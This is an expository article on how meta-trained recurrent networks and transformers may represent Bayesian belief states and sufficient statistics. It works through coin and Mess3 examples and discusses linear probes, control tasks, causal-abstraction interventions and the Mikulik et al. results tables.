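# Belief states and sufficient statistics inside meta-trained sequence predictors

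## Sufficient statistics and belief states in sequence prediction

A sequence predictor reads symbols one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. The source of the symbols has details the predictor cannot observe, such as the bias of a coin or the current state of a machine that moves between hidden states. An ideal predictor maintains a probability distribution over these details, updates it by Bayes' rule as symbols arrive, and uses it to predict the next symbol. When the details are hidden states, this distribution is called a belief state. A sufficient statistic is any summary of the past symbols that keeps all the information relevant to inferring the details.

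Neural networks can learn to make nearly ideal forecasts without anyone programming Bayes' rule into them. Good forecasts alone don't show how the network produces them. It might update explicitly, using a rule that applies across histories to form a compact belief from the evidence, or it might store a separate answer for each training history, like a lookup table. To look for the difference inside a network, an experimenter first has to know which forecasts are ideal and which summaries of the past are enough to produce them.

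### Why log loss leads to Bayesian forecasts

Meta-training means training one network on sequences from many tasks, so that with fixed weights it adapts to a new task from the sequence alone. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this training as a loop. Each iteration draws a new task θ from the task prior P(θ), the probability distribution over training tasks, and generates a sequence from that task. The network's memory is reset, and it then reads the sequence one symbol at a time, without receiving θ. The log loss for each symbol is minus the logarithm of the probability the network had given to that symbol. At the end of the sequence, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly to lower the total loss.

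Write τ for a whole sequence and π(τ) for the probability the network assigns to it, the product of its step-by-step forecasts. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,[-\log \pi(\tau)] \;=\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

The task has dropped out of the right-hand side. What remains is the cross-entropy between the network's distribution and the mixture P(τ), that is, the sequence distribution averaged over all tasks. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of P, which the network cannot affect, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to π, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. So the lowest expected loss belongs to π* = P. Conditioning that mixture on the symbols so far gives the forecast at each step:

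$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the tasks' forecasts, weighting each by the task's posterior, which is its probability given the data so far. The mixture's forecasts adapt because the weights change with every symbol.

They also adapt quickly. The mixture contains the true task θ* as one of its terms, so it gives any sequence at least P(θ*) times the probability that θ* gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor told the task in advance by at most log 1/P(θ*), however long the sequence is. With eight equally likely tasks, this bound is three bits.

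The argument holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training reaches the minimum. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the same two requirements, expressiveness and full convergence, and notes that the network then adapts through its activations, without changing its weights. The result also covers only histories that training can produce. Ortega and colleagues point out that accuracy on other inputs, in particular sequences longer than the training sequences, depends on how well the network generalizes.

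That result concerns the network's outputs. Ortega and colleagues also claim that, internally, the network's memory acts as a sufficient statistic of the past, and that the trained network is a state machine whose states are such statistics. Some version of this must be true of any network whose memory is its only access to earlier symbols, because the memory must contain whatever the forecasts depend on. But this doesn't imply that the memory is compact. They acknowledge that the training objective does not enforce a minimal state machine, and that runs from different random starting weights can produce different state machines.

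### The coin and its two counts

The gap between outputs and insides is easiest to see with a coin. Suppose each task is a coin with a fixed probability θ of heads, and the task prior is uniform between 0 and 1. After h heads and t tails in some particular order, the likelihood of θ is θ^h(1−θ)^t. The probability of another head is the average of θ under the posterior:

$$P(\text{heads}\mid h,t)=\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^t\,d\theta}=\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

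Before any toss, the forecast is 1/2. It is 2/3 after one head, 3/4 after two heads, and 8/12 after seven heads and three tails. The formula doesn't depend on the order of the tosses, so the counts of heads and tails are enough to compute the forecast.

In a sequence of ten tosses, the predictor makes its forecasts after histories of length zero to nine. There are 1,023 such histories but only 55 different pairs of counts. A machine with 55 states that adds one to a count at each toss makes exactly the same forecasts, with the same loss, as a table with 1,023 stored entries. No measurement of performance on ten-toss sequences could therefore distinguish them.

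Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network of 20 LSTM cells (units with a gated memory) on 1,000 batches of 100 ten-toss sequences, and plotted its memory states along their two main directions of variation. The plot resembled the lattice predicted by theory, in which head-then-tail and tail-then-head lead to the same point. This is some evidence that histories with equal counts produce similar memory states. But the comparison was made by eye, and the training data covered every possible input many times. Only 1,024 different ten-toss sequences exist. Under a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the rarest of them, those with five heads, each have probability 1/2,772, so each would appear about 36 times in 100,000 draws. The lattice therefore cannot show that the network's rule extends to histories outside its training data.

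### Kinds of sufficiency

"Sufficient" has several meanings, and the experiments on networks depend on which one is meant. Chedid (2026) distinguishes two of them in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*. In the classical sense, which goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher, a summary S of the data is sufficient for a parameter θ if the distribution of the data given S doesn't depend on θ. The counts of heads and tails are sufficient for a coin's bias in this sense, because given seven heads and three tails, every ordering is equally likely whatever the bias. In the predictive sense, a summary of the symbols so far is sufficient for the next symbol if, for every history that can occur, the ideal forecast from the summary equals the ideal forecast from the full history. Such a summary never merges two histories that call for different forecasts.

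Sufficiency for the next symbol is a weak property, since the forecast itself trivially has it. But a coin predictor that stored only its forecast could not update it correctly. The forecast probability of heads is 1/2 before any toss, after one head and one tail, and after two of each. If the next toss is a head, the correct forecasts become 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7 respectively. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, distinguish a next-step sufficient statistic from one that is sufficient for the whole future. They call a sufficient statistic minimal if it can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic. For the coin, the pair of head and tail counts is minimal and sufficient for the whole future, while the full record of tosses is also sufficient but far from minimal.

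The minimal sufficient statistic depends on the task prior. Chedid considers two equally likely coins, one giving the symbol A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Each A multiplies the odds in favor of the first coin by four and each B divides them by four, so the posterior depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs. After AAB the difference is 1, the posterior for the first coin is 0.8, and the forecast for another A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A single A leads to the same posterior and forecast. With a uniform prior over biases, however, the two histories need different forecasts, 3/5 for AAB and 2/3 for A. A network that tracked only the difference would therefore predict optimally on the two-coin tasks but not on tasks drawn from the uniform prior, so an experimenter has to work out the right statistic from the training distribution before searching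 for it.

Chedid splits excess log loss into two parts. One is the predictive information missing from the network's summary of the context. The other is the error of the prediction head, the last stage of the network, in using what the summary retains. Suppose two equally common contexts have correct forecasts of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) but share one summary. The best possible head can only predict (0.5, 0.5), which gives an average excess loss of 0.368 nats (units of information in natural logarithms). A head that predicts (0.6, 0.4) adds another 0.020. Neither part can be negative, so a network with almost no excess loss must pass its head a vector that is nearly sufficient for predicting the next symbol, though not necessarily later ones.

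### Hidden states and the belief update

A coin's bias stays put for the whole sequence. In a hidden Markov model the unseen thing moves: the process steps at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. One can describe it with a matrix T^(x) for each symbol x, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, being in state i, emits x and goes to state j. Let η be the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities over the hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the update after symbol x as

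$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator holds, for each state, the joint probability of seeing x and ending up in that state. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the entries add up to one again. It is Bayes' rule together with the possible move.

The standard test case is a family of processes named Mess3, with three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C, one symbol typical of each state. Two numbers define a member of the family. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, explain α as the strength of each state's preference for its own symbol and x (here a parameter, not a symbol) as the readiness to change state. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the process stays where it is with probability 0.7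 or moves to either of the other states with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the symbol of the state it has reached with probability 0.6, or either of the other symbols with probability 0.2 each. Multiplying the two stages gives the matrix for A:

$$T^{(A)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.42&0.03&0.03\\0.09&0.14&0.03\\0.09&0.03&0.14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices for B and C follow by relabeling the states.

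The initial belief gives each state equal probability, which is the long-run distribution of this process. The columns of T^(A) sum to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, so if the first symbol is an A, the numerator is (0.200, 0.067, 0.067). Dividing by its total, 1/3, gives the new belief (0.600, 0.200, 0.200). If the second symbol is also an A, the numerator is (0.288, 0.052, 0.052) and its total is 0.392, so the belief becomes (0.735, 0.133, 0.133). If the second symbol is a B instead, the numerator is (0.096, 0.156, 0.052) and its total is 0.304, so the second state becomes the most likely.

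| Symbols so far | Belief over the three states | Forecast for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.392, 0.304, 0.304 |
| AA | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.422, 0.289, 0.289 |
| AB | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.329, 0.373, 0.298 |
| BA | 0.513, 0.316, 0.171 | 0.373, 0.329, 0.298 |

Symbol counts are not enough to determine the belief, because order matters. AB and BA contain the same symbols but lead to different beliefs, since the more recent symbol is better evidence about the current state. Even an unbroken run of As only raises the first entry toward 9/11, about 0.818, because the process could have changed state at any step.

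The coin is a hidden Markov model whose state never changes, so the same equation applies. For Chedid's two coins, the matrices are diagonal, with entries 0.8 and 0.2 for A and the reverse for B. Diagonal matrices have the same product in any order, so the order of tosses does not matter. The Mess3 matrices do not commute, so the predictor needs the belief itself.

Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, the probability simplex for three states. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the center represents equal probabilities. Shai and colleagues plotted the Mess3 beliefs for all possible histories and got a fractal specific enough to look for in a trained transformer's activations.

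### Why the next symbol requires the whole future

Although training rewards only the forecast of the next symbol, a network can need to distinguish histories that lead to the same forecast. A process that Shai and colleagues use as an illustration shows why. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose a predictor starts without knowing its place in the cycle. After 01, it can infer that a random bit is next, so the right forecast is even odds. After 10, it could be at either of two equally likely places in the cycle, one followed by a 0 and the other by a 1, so the right forecast is again even odds. If a 0 arrives next in both cases, the right forecasts differ, because the symbol after 010 must be 0 and the symbol after 100 must be 1. A predictor that merged the two histories when their forecasts agreed would have to make the same forecast for both, so it could not be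 right in both cases.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, turned this into a general theory. They put two histories in the same class, called a causal state, when both give the same probabilities for the entire future. One can build these classes by grouping histories that agree on the next symbol, then splitting groups whose members disagree about the next two symbols, then the next three, until no further splits occur. They proved that causal states predict as well as the complete past, and that no equally predictive set of states has lower entropy, meaning that none needs less memory on average. They also proved that any set of states that predicts as well with as little memory is the same set, apart from the labels and histories of probability zero. Causal states are thus the minimal sufficient statistic for the future. The minimality theorem holds for predicting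 futures of every length, but a coarser set of states could predict just the next few symbols equally well with less memory.

A short argument, which Shalizi and Shalizi use as the basis of an algorithm, connects next-symbol training to sufficiency for the whole future. Suppose a statistic is next-step sufficient and one can compute its new value from its old value and the new symbol alone. If two histories have the same value, their forecasts for the next symbol agree. Appending the same symbol to both gives them equal new values, so the forecasts after that agree as well. Repeating this step and multiplying the forecasts shows that every future string has the same probability after either history, so the statistic is sufficient for the whole future. The original results assume symbols from a discrete set. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states*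 (2026) extends the step from one-symbol to full predictive sufficiency to cover standard Borel spaces, a class that includes real-valued data.

That whole argument requires the second assumption, that the new value depends only on the old value and the new symbol. Only some network designs guarantee this.

### Recurrent networks, transformers and probes

At each step, a recurrent network takes the latest symbol and its previous memory vector, and computes a forecast and a new memory vector. It has no other access to the past. If it forecasts ideally at every step on sequences of unlimited length, its memory must therefore hold everything about the past that bears on the future. The requirement is weaker for finite training sequences, because the network can lose distinctions that only matter after the sequence ends without making its training forecasts worse.

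A transformer, by contrast, keeps a separate vector for every position in the sequence. Together these vectors form the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention lets each position collect information from itself and all earlier positions. It gives them non-negative weights that sum to one and adds up their weighted contributions. A small feedforward network then processes each position on its own. All positions go through a layer at the same time, and no single memory vector has to carry the past forward, because the model can attend to every earlier position at each new symbol.

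*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what this permits. Half of the sequences are ACA and half are BCB. The second symbol is always C, so an ideal predictor can produce the same final vector after A as after B. If it then produces different vectors after AC and BC, it can complete each sequence correctly and achieve the lowest possible loss. But the vector at the first position is not enough to generate the rest of the sequence, because it does not encode which symbol came first. It is therefore not a belief state in the paper's sense, which is any vector from which one could sample the whole remaining future. This sense is broader than a posterior over hidden states. A transformer can still distinguish AC from BC because attention at the position of the C can read the first symbol. A recurrent network could not, because if its memory were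 the same after A and B, it would remain the same after the C.

The theory therefore makes a firm prediction for recurrent networks but only a suggestion for transformers. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position. Even this hypothesis seems too strong as a general rule. In a longer version of the example, with the sequences ACCA and BCCB, the position of the first C could lack any trace of the opening symbol, because the model can retrieve that symbol directly from the first position when it processes the second C. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the absence of any built-in pressure to compress and adds a training objective to supply it. Whether an ordinary transformer holds a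 compact belief at each position depends on what gradient descent finds, so only experiments can establish it.

The basic tool for such experiments is the linear probe, a linear map fitted to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To probe for belief states, the experimenter runs many sequences through the trained network, records the activation vector a at each position, and uses the update equation to compute the correct belief b for the same symbols. Least-squares regression then finds the matrix W and offset c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b. If the fit is close on held-out sequences, a linear readout can recover the belief from the activations.

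A close fit can mean different things for different processes. On Mess3 with the values above, the forecast for A is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of the first state, and the other two symbols follow the same formula with their own states. The three forecasts therefore determine the belief exactly, so a probe that finds the belief may be reading only the forecast the network is about to output. On the 0-1-random process, different beliefs can give the same forecast, so the forecast alone does not determine the belief. The fit does not show how the network arrived at the vector for either process. A table that stored one belief per history would fit just as well as a network that computed beliefs by a common rule, and Shai and colleagues note that they did not directly test whether the representations they found are used to carry out Bayesian updating.

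## How updating differs from a lookup table

For the coin with a uniform prior, a machine that counts heads and tails makes the same forecasts as a table of all histories. The counting machine can take two forms, so there are at least three ways to make the ideal forecast after every history of up to 20 tosses.

A history table stores one forecast for each string of heads and tails, so covering every string of length 0 to 20 takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^20 = 2,097,151 entries. The entries for HHT and HTH both contain 3/5, but nothing in the table connects them.

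A state table has one entry for each pair of head and tail counts. After n tosses the number of heads can take n + 1 values, so a sequence of 20 tosses needs 1 + 2 + … + 21 = 231 entries. Each entry contains a forecast and, except after the last toss, two transitions. The entry for two heads and one tail leads to (3, 1) after a head and (2, 2) after a tail.

A formula machine stores no forecasts. It keeps two running counts, adds one to the right count after each toss, and computes (h+1)/(h+t+2).

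The state table updates a compact belief, because HHT, HTH and THH all lead to the same entry. But it stores a separate update step for each entry. The formula machine uses the same step everywhere, so it still works on sequences too long for either table. How much smaller a state table is than a history table depends on the process. All nine two-symbol histories of the Mess3 process lead to different beliefs, so an exact state table would need as many entries for them as a history table.

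### Block's argument

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a history table to argue that behavior alone does not determine whether a system is intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, as in Turing's test, where a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so Block imagined programmers who list every one in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because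 the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

For any limit on sequence length, a finite table can reproduce any given predictor's outputs. Testing outputs within that limit therefore cannot prove that a machine updates, even on a task like forecasting coin tosses, which takes no intelligence.

The obvious objection to Block's lookup table is its size. He considers an estimate that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That reply doesn't help with trained networks, where size matters because the question is what an actual machine does. Block also considers amending the definition of intelligence to require sensible replies without an exponential search, but he answers that this concedes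 his point by putting a condition on the internal processing.

The reply *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whoever is right, behavior can sometimes reveal that a trained network is using a lookup table, because the network can learn only from its training sequences, whereas Block's programmers could fill in every entry.

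### What the counts rule out

A history table with 2,097,151 entries takes up about 16.8 million bits at eight bits per forecast. The small transformers in Mohammadpour and Franke's *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (2026) have 4,051 parameters, or about 130,000 bits at 32 bits each, so a network of that size could not store an arbitrary table that large. To forecast accurately after every one of those coin histories, it would have to share computation between some of them.

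But the coin's table is far from arbitrary. The 231 forecasts in the state table take only 1,848 bits, plus the transitions, so counting bits gives no reason to prefer the formula to the state table. It also doesn't rule out a partial history table. Sequences with at most four heads or at most four tails make up 1.2 percent of all 20-toss sequences but have 48 percent of the probability under the uniform prior. A network could store answers for these and make rough guesses for the rest.

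For a small task, comparing the number of histories with the number of parameters can't rule out a lookup table. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks read symbols in groups of three, and only the current group matters for predicting the next symbol. Their task's rules allow only 91 histories within a group after which the next symbol is uncertain, and 4,051 parameters could plausibly hold a table for those.

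The size of a network's memory vector is an even weaker guide to whether it uses a lookup table. Twenty-one bits are enough to give each of the 2,097,151 histories its own label, so a single 32-bit number could identify the whole history. Even an untrained network can store much of what it has read. The weights are a tighter limit because they have to turn that record into a forecast.

### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

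A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task instead of reading the answer from the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words by part of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

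A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was about as accurate on parts of speech but much better at memorizing, so its success was weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike real language. Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because probes might exploit that position. A similar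 control for belief states would shuffle the correct beliefs among histories of equal length that end in the same symbol.

A linear belief probe would probably do well on such controls. A probe reading a vector of 64 numbers has 65 adjustable values for each belief coordinate, while the Mess3 process has 9,840 histories of one to eight symbols. If each history had a random belief, the probe would on average explain less than 1 percent of the variation. A close fit to the true beliefs therefore doesn't come from the probe memorizing them. The network could still have memorized them, because a stored table of beliefs can give a probe both a close fit and high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. Even if it does, the network may not use that representation.

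### Interventions and causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of information that a network holds but does not use. The network adds three digits x, y and z. Its three hidden units compute x + y, x + y + z, and z. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, even though the output depends only on the second. Trained networks can have the same problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes a probe that read Mess3 beliefs almost perfectly from directions the network did not use.

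Geiger and colleagues detect this with an interchange intervention. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), and copies the activation at that location from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the tiny network, the first unit changes from 3 to 9 but the output stays at 6, so the hypothesis fails for that unit. If the predictions hold for all pairs of inputs and all variables of the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that also correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

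Geiger and colleagues compared probes with interchange interventions on BERT, a transformer they had fine-tuned to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location examined, and using selectivity did not qualitatively change this result. Interchange interventions found only a few locations where the information affected the output as predicted. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that makes no errors on ordinary inputs but does not respond to interchanges as the hypothesized algorithm would. Interventions can therefore distinguish between algorithms that produce the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

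Matches are rarely perfect, so researchers usually report the share of interchanges that give the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this share as a measure of approximate abstraction. A single score can mislead if a network computes beliefs for some histories and stores answers for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead looks for subsets of inputs where interchanges almost always give the predicted output.

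Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends on how freely the experimenter may match the network's states to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. One condition is that different inputs always produce different internal states. A history table satisfies this by design, so a flexible enough map could make it look like a machine that updates beliefs. Their nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy even on untrained language models, but did badly on sentences with names absent from the data used to fit them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define implementing an algorithm relative to a permitted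 class of maps, and argue that generalization and prediction are the best setting for such questions. For belief states, a sensible standard is that a simple map fitted on some histories also works on others.

### Five tests

Mohammadpour and Franke point out that earlier studies of belief states in transformers examined cases from the training set and did not always include interventions. Either limitation means that a lookup table could still explain the results. Five tests together make that explanation much less plausible.

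Histories with the same posterior, such as HHT, HTH and THH, should produce nearly the same internal vector. HT and HHTT should produce different vectors because their posteriors differ, even though both call for a forecast of 1/2. A network that passes this test ignores the order of the tosses and represents more than its next forecast. A state table passes automatically. A history table can also pass if each entry holds the two counts and the experimenter examines only the retrieved entry. The test is less useful on Mess3, where the experimenter mostly has to compare beliefs that are close but not equal.

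A network's states should also change as Bayes' rule requires. On Mess3, for example, each new symbol should move the represented belief to the one that the update equation gives. If every network state can be mapped to a belief so that transitions and forecasts agree, the relation between the network and the Bayesian predictor is called simulation. Simulation shows that the network's states carry the right beliefs from step to step, but a history table also passes this test, because when each history is mapped to its correct belief, adding a symbol changes the belief exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Mapping beliefs to network states is a stricter test because it needs a single state for each belief, and a history table has three states for two heads and one tail, one for each order. For a transformer, even perfect agreement between neighboring positions doesn't show that it computed the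 later belief from the earlier one, since it could have computed both directly from the symbols.

Forecasts must also stay right on inputs absent from training. Passing this test rules out a table of histories, which has no entry for a new history, but a table of states can still pass if the new histories lead to states seen in training. A random half of all 20-toss sequences, for example, covers practically all 231 pairs of head and tail counts. To remove the entry for seven heads and three tails, the experimenter has to withhold every sequence whose first ten tosses give those counts. Mohammadpour and Franke note that the theory of optimal prediction does not determine what a network will do in states absent from its training, so success there is informative. But a table might get close by using the entry for a similar history. After 20 tosses, miscounting by one head changes the forecast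 by only 1/22. When the right forecast is 1/2, this raises the expected log loss by about 0.004 nats, so the experimenter needs to measure small errors and compare them with those of a nearest-match table.

Changing the represented belief should change the output by the predicted amount. With the Mess3 values used earlier, raising the probability of the first state by 0.10 should raise the forecast for A by 0.022. Emneby and colleagues call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that the output after such a change matches the correct output for the new belief. A pass shows that the later stages of the network use the belief. It is little evidence about the earlier stages, because a table that stored a belief for each history and passed it to a shared output stage would do equally well. Copying a complete state between runs is a weaker test. Suppose the state after TTH replaces the state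 after HHT, and the next toss is a head. A counting machine and a history table would both forecast 1/2, since the table continues from its entry for TTH. A better edit adds one head to the represented count without copying a state from another run.

The last test is to trace the computation in the weights. For the coin, this means finding the weights that add a fixed amount to one quantity for each head and a fixed amount to another for each tail, and then the stage that turns the two quantities into a forecast. A complete trace can distinguish the formula from both kinds of table, because tables need weights tied to particular histories or states. It may also reveal a shallow shortcut that combines all the symbols at once, which still counts as explicit updating if the same rule applies across histories. An incomplete trace can miss a table, because the traced weights may compute a rough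 belief while others store corrections for familiar histories. One check is to disable everything outside the trace and see whether the forecasts remain accurate on both familiar and new histories.

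## Recurrent networks trained on coin tosses, Gaussian draws and bandits

Ortega and colleagues claimed that a trained network's memory works as a state machine whose states are sufficient statistics, but their evidence was a plot that they judged by eye. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim quantitatively. They trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks with exact Bayesian solutions, then tried to translate each network's memory states into the states of the Bayesian solution, and back. Translating from the network to the Bayesian solution worked well, but the reverse often failed. The reason it failed matters for judging whether the networks kept a compact belief.

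### The tasks and the networks

Ten of the tasks are prediction tasks. In each episode, a hidden parameter is drawn from a known prior, and the network predicts each of 20 observations before seeing it. Three tasks use coins and three use a three-sided die, with different priors over the probabilities. Two use exponentially distributed numbers with an unknown rate, and two use Gaussian draws with an unknown mean and a known variance.

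For the Gaussian tasks, the belief about the unknown mean is itself Gaussian, so two numbers describe it: its mean m and its precision p, which is one divided by its variance. If each draw has precision τ, the update after a draw x is

$$m'=\frac{pm+\tau x}{p+\tau},\qquad p'=p+\tau.$$

Suppose m starts at 0 and both precisions are 1. A draw of 2 moves the belief to m = 1 and p = 2, and then a draw of 4 moves it to m = 2 and p = 3. The same draws in the opposite order lead to the same belief. Since the draws are real numbers, a test sequence almost never repeats a training sequence, so a table of past histories could at best return the answer for a similar history.

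The other four tasks are two-armed bandits, in which the network chooses 20 times between two levers with unknown average rewards. In two of them, each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the belief consists of four counts, the successes and failures of each lever. In the other two, the rewards are Gaussian. The exact solution turns the belief into a choice using precomputed scores called Gittins indices.

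Mikulik and colleagues used LSTM networks with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM layer carries two numbers per unit from step to step, so the memory is a vector of 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits. The researchers trained the prediction networks on log loss and the bandit networks on reward, repeating the training ten times per task from different random weights.

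### Simulation, exact and approximate

Let N and M be two state machines that read the same symbols. M simulates N if there is a function φ from the states of N to the states of M that satisfies two conditions:

- **Transitions:** if N goes from state s to state s′ on reading x, then M goes from φ(s) to φ(s′) on reading x.
- **Outputs:** for every state s and input x, N in state s gives the same output as M in state φ(s).

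If each machine simulates the other, Mikulik and colleagues treat them as computationally equivalent.

The second direction is harder for a coin predictor to satisfy. A counting machine simulates a history machine, which remembers the full order of the tosses, but the history machine can't simulate the counting machine. The history machine is in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the counting machine is in the same state after both.

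An LSTM's memory is continuous, so the conditions can't be expected to hold exactly, and Mikulik and colleagues measured how nearly they hold. They ran the network and the Bayesian solution on the same inputs. They then reduced the network's memory to its n leading principal components, the directions in which it varies most, where n is the number of values in the Bayesian state (between two and four). They whitened both sets of states to put all components on the same scale. Finally, they trained a small feedforward network with three hidden layers on 500 episodes to map one machine's states onto the other's, and tested it on another 500.

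The state error is the mean squared difference between the mapped states and the true ones. To measure the output error, the researchers placed the mapped state in the receiving machine and compared its output with the original machine's. The LSTM needs a full memory vector, but the map from Bayesian states supplies only n components, so they set the others to their average values.

### How close the match was

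The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions. For prediction, the comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's forecast and the Bayesian one, summed over the 20 steps. On the coin with a uniform prior, this divergence fell from 3.178 before training to 0.006 after. A predictor that ignored the data and always gave even odds would score about 2.72. On the first Gaussian task, the trained networks scored 0.014, against about 5.41 for a predictor that always repeated its initial forecast.

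These are the medians over ten runs, with the untrained value before each arrow and the trained value after it:

| Task and prior | Behavior | State error, LSTM to Bayes | Output error, LSTM to Bayes | State error, Bayes to LSTM | Output error, Bayes to LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, Beta(1, 1) | 3.178 → 0.006 | 0.343 → 0.031 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.209 → 0.015 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
| Coin, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 5.069 → 0.007 | 0.350 → 0.025 | 0.356 → 0.0008 | 0.153 → 0.014 | 0.242 → 0.088 |
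| Coin, Beta(1, 5) | 6.079 → 0.001 | 0.445 → 0.023 | 0.419 → 0.0002 | 0.326 → 0.010 | 0.289 → 0.156 |
| Die, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | 3.755 → 0.005 | 0.091 → 0.014 | 0.194 → 0.001 | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.176 → 0.010 |
| Die, Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 6.865 → 0.007 | 0.052 → 0.012 | 0.411 → 0.001 | 0.051 → 0.003 | 0.325 → 0.024 |
| Die, Dirichlet(1, 1, 0.1) | 9.204 → 0.006 | 0.050 → 0.010 | 0.797 → 0.001 | 0.064 → 0.005 | 0.438 → 0.024 |
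| Gaussian, Normal(0, 1) | 9.849 → 0.014 | 0.356 → 0.116 | 0.375 → 0.010 | 0.073 → 0.040 | 0.461 → 0.111 |
| Gaussian, Normal(1, 1) | 25.304 → 0.030 | 0.214 → 0.011 | 4.567 → 0.013 | 0.015 → 0.006 | 1.277 → 0.746 |
| Exponential, Gamma(1, 0.5) | 155.484 → 0.066 | 0.415 → 0.193 | 120,000 → 0.842 | 0.061 → 0.016 | 10.804 → 0.412 |
| Exponential, Gamma(5, 1) | 240.721 → 0.005 | 0.185 → 0.028 | 13,000,000 → 0.002 | 0.217 → 0.021 | 12.984 → 0.601 |
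| Bandit, Beta(1, 1) | 0.109 → 0.005 | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
| Bandit, Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2) | 0.151 → 0.004 | 0.028 → 0.040 | 0.150 → 0.004 | 0.051 → 0.095 | 0.005 → 0.008 |
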